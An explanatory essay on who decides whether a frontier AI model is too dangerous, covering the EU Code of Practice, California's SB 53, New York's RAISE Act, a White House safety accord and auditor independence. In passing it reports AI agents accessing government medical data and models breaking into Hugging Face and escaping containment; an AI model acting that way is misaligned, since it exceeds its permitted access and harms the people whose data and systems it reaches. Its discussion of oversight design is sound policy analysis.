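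After a release, outside testers can sometimes catch a mistake by discovering an ability that the company's staff missed. They cannot do this for a model that the company uses only internally, so a wrong finding could stand for months without anyone outside knowing that a decision had been made.

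## Laws, government agreements and the case for deciding outside the company

Until 2025 an AI company could choose who decided whether a model was too dangerous, and had no legal duty to explain the decision to a government. The European Union and California have since changed that, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026 six companies also promised the White House to set up certain internal checks.

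### The EU's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models they offer in Europe. These risks include serious threats to public health and safety. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out detailed commitments that companies can sign to show they meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter splits responsibility for systemic risk four ways, much as the three lines model does.

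| Responsibility | Who holds it | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | The board |
| Ownership | Executives who also run research or product development | First line |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | Second line |
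| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate, reporting to the board or another independent body | Third line |

The strictest rule about posts in any of these laws and agreements bars the executive in charge of monitoring from also running research or products. In October 2024, before the Code existed, Anthropic made its chief science officer the Responsible Scaling Officer. A company that relied on its chief science officer for monitoring today would have to appoint someone else or defend its own arrangement to the regulator. Signatories also commit to giving the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer would need computing power to repeat a doubtful test.

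A company that adopts this division of responsibilities in full counts as meeting the commitment, but others may divide responsibilities differently if that suits their structure. Smaller companies need only assign monitoring to one executive, who may also run research.

The Code leaves some doubt about who decides that a risk is acceptable. Its glossary defines systemic risk assessment to include that decision. If "risk assessments" has the same meaning in the rule on monitoring, the decision belongs to the chief risk officer. But the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing the assessment process, and the Code has no rule for resolving disagreements between them and the risk officer.

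Signatories must also write a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, list the conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable, and describe how it decided to proceed. OpenAI's public account of the Astra finding identified the people behind it only as "we", but an official who received a similar account could ask who they were.

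However, a company does not need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. It can submit its report on the day it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies a shorter version first and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The public may see only a summary.

Companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and comply with the AI Act another way, but they can't opt out of the act itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary compliance tool but thinks it may indicate the norms that will shape what the rest of the world expects of AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide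 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they set capability thresholds and how they review risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure these processes are followed.

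SB 53 does not require a chief risk officer, a board committee or an internal audit team. A company could leave all five powers with its chief executive and still comply, as long as it described this honestly in its framework.

But a company has to follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic's executives withheld a Risk Report from the board, they could be breaking state law as well as company policy. Each fine is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine.

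The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that requires the chief risk officer to sign every determination is easier to violate than one in which "senior leaders review the results". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The attorney general could therefore act against a company whose executive hid a test result, but would have a weak case if the executive had sincerely interpreted "meaningful" assistance too narrowly.

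Large developers also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Officials can learn this way about a dangerous model a company has never released, but they still depend on the company's own assessment.

### Protection for the people who run the tests

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

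Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints. They must update the person who complained every month and inform officers and directors, except anyone the complaint accuses, at least every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

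This legal protection against retaliation is considerably better than a company's own promise, because a court can enforce it. It helps most when an executive has suppressed a result or skipped a step in the published framework. Like Anthropic's internal channels, it helps less when an employee honestly disagrees with a finding, because the disagreement may not involve a specific and substantial danger. Outside evaluators do not get this protection because they are not employees.

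### How much detail California will want

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53. Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 deals with this by relying on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

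How detailed a framework has to be is still undecided, and this could matter as much as the statute for the question of who decides. Outsiders will learn little if California accepts a sentence about senior leaders. If it expects companies to name the post that makes the determination and the rule for settling disagreements, the attorney general could check whether the person in that post really decided.

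The Carnegie study also concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will rely more on trusting AI companies than on verifying their claims.

### New York's abandoned ban

California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have challenged a launch in court as too risky, even if the company had followed its own procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to SB 53, and they dropped the ban.

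The amended act requires companies to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not specify who inside the company decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The act has no whistleblower rules of its own.

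The American and European rules could reinforce each other. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, and includes a section on who is responsible for risk. If a company copied the Code's four-way split of responsibility into the framework it publishes in California, the state's attorney general could enforce that voluntary European arrangement.

### The White House accord

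On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the two-page document sets out four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what models can do during training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
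- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the people running the controls and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies already had several of these practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's board, for instance, had a safety committee.

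The accord does not state who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, or who accepts the residual risk. It also does not require the internal team to be independent of the research chief. The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a biology test ran on schedule and triggered an alarm at the chosen score, even if that score was far too high.

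Nobody enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might later make sense, but Duball notes that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

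| Instrument | Required inside the company | Binding? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Four responsibilities, with monitoring kept apart from research and products in larger companies, or a suitable alternative | The Code is voluntary; the AI Act's duties bind | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Governance practices of the company's choice; an anonymous reporting channel | Yes | California's attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation |
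| RAISE Act | A published framework, with no prescribed posts | Yes, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| White House accord | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | No | Nobody |

### Who chooses the accord's auditors

The accord's deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will check, and before its board committee has met. Executives could therefore choose the firm that will assess their own controls. Since the Enron scandal, American law has required listed companies to let a committee of independent directors choose their financial auditor. An AI company could do the same by having its committee meet before hiring the auditor, but the accord does not require it.

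Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls could later audit them, which financial audit rules would forbid. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, publish their methods and submit to independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate.

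Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules. The proposals are still sensible, because a buyer has no other easy way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. But they let the company choose and pay its auditor. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported far more truthfully after researchers took away the factories' control over both.

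The market for these audits is also very small. An auditor paid equally by two of the six signatories would lose half its income from the accord if it offended one of them. Since the White House published the dates only four weeks before the hiring deadline, companies may well hire firms they already know.

One solution would be for the six companies to pay into a common fund and let somebody else use it to appoint and pay the auditors. Auditors could then keep being paid even when their findings were unwelcome. But evaluators would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, which they need for their research and reputation. The EU Code takes some account of this by defining an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

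### A standards body without a government

A safety standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could run such a fund. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. CNN reported in September that it would test advanced models before release.

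*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine brokers or expel them from the business. If three companies set up a body on their own, they could ignore its findings or leave.

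A shared body could still help by giving several companies the same threshold and tests, so that no one company could quietly lower its standard before a launch. It could also employ testers who do not depend on a single research chief. But its founders all want to release models, so they might agree on a lenient threshold, and none of them would have a reason to object.

Other proposals would involve outsiders more closely in evaluating models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk wants rival companies, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models.

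Musk's idea has an advantage over the others because rivals have the skills to draw out a hidden ability and would enjoy finding it. They could therefore act as the opposing advocate that Dewatripont and Tirole recommended. But they would also gain from delaying a competitor's launch, so somebody else would have to judge their findings. Companies would be reluctant to show their best models to a rival, and a government would probably object to sharing them with a foreign company.

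Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Bogen wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibility. An embedded evaluator who finds a dangerous ability but can tell only the research chief is in much the same position as Enron's risk analysts.

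### Jackson's argument against leaving it to companies

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson was alarmed that the decision had been OpenAI's to make. This was partly because OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. But Jackson's main argument would apply even to a company without these failures. The best model attracts customers, so a company that holds one back risks losing them to a competitor. Google, Meta and xAI had even more reason to take risks because they were behind. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

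The point about competitors is the hardest for defenders of internal reform to answer. A company can give its chief risk officer a secure job, a generous budget and a veto, and its rivals can still release an equally dangerous model soon afterwards. An outside authority that applied one standard to everybody would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, because a company that had to wait would know that its rivals faced the same test. Competition was also Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

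Companies can also fail to act on internal warnings. OpenAI did not heed employees' security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites.

A government could have the power to block a model's release while leaving the company free to withhold it. One reader replied to Jackson that only OpenAI could decide not to release a model it had created. That is right in one sense, since no sensible regulator would force a company to launch something it considered unsafe, but it doesn't mean the company should be free to launch whatever it considers safe.

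### What outsiders could get wrong

Outsiders would still depend heavily on evidence from inside the company. They need access to the model without its safeguards, enough computing power, and people who know how to bring out its full capabilities. Even then, they may find less than the developer's own staff. The outside firm Irregular got weaker results from GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI's experts did. An authority that relied only on Irregular's results might have concluded that the model was below the Critical threshold.

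This argument strongly supports letting outsiders work alongside the company's testers and see all their results. Outsiders with the same evidence can interpret it without wanting the model to launch, so the argument is a weak reason to leave the final judgement to the company.

Timing is a harder problem, because many decisions arise during training or internal use, long before there is a release to approve. No government office could hold a hearing within the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to check a serious security alarm. A licence that covered only releases would also not apply to a model that a company used internally for months.

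Governments also have their own interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines. Intelligence agencies protect their country's computers, but they may also want to use a model that can break into other countries' systems. An administration might approve a model too easily because it wants to win a technological race, or delay one because it has a grudge against the company. NASA had no shareholders, but it accepted more risk with Starliner because it wanted a second supplier.

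The supply of independent experts is limited too. By the time the Carnegie study appeared, one writer had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the California office that receives companies' risk summaries, and one adviser had moved to OpenAI. These moves were not improper, and the state office needs such people, but an official who expects to work for a developer one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

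### Which powers could move

These objections do not apply equally to all five powers.

| Power | What could move outside | What would have to stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Nearly all of it | Advice on what tests can measure |
| Gathering the evidence | Repeat tests and a minimum amount of testing | Daily tests during training |
| Making the determination | The final finding before a release or wide internal use | Provisional findings when something looks wrong |
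| Choosing the response | The limit on residual risk and a veto over release | Designing safeguards and stopping work in an emergency |
| Checking the process | Nearly all of it | Routine checks and keeping records |

The threshold is a good candidate for outside control because an outside body could set it months before a launch without seeing any company's secrets. Setting it also means deciding how much danger the public should tolerate, and an AI company has no more right to make that choice than an aircraft maker does. The main risk is that a government would update its thresholds too slowly, so it would need a fixed review schedule and an emergency procedure.

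The company and an outside panel would have to share the decision about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Company staff could decide at any time, as a precaution, that it had, and pause the work immediately. Before a release or wide internal use, the panel would examine the evidence, order further tests if necessary and make the final decision by a deadline. If the panel missed the deadline, the company would treat the model as over the threshold. The company could be more cautious than the panel required, but it could not be less cautious.

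Such a panel would delay some harmless models, and a small developer might struggle to pay for the tests. Unless the panel used its power to order tests, it would also catch few extra threshold crossings, because it would be relying on the company's report, which would contain any mistakes the testers had made.

A government can also change who decides inside a company without making the technical judgement itself. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did this when they attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring, including a board committee's power to halt a release. They could do so because OpenAI needed them not to oppose the restructuring. To give directors at other developers the same power, lawmakers would have to require it, and neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act does.
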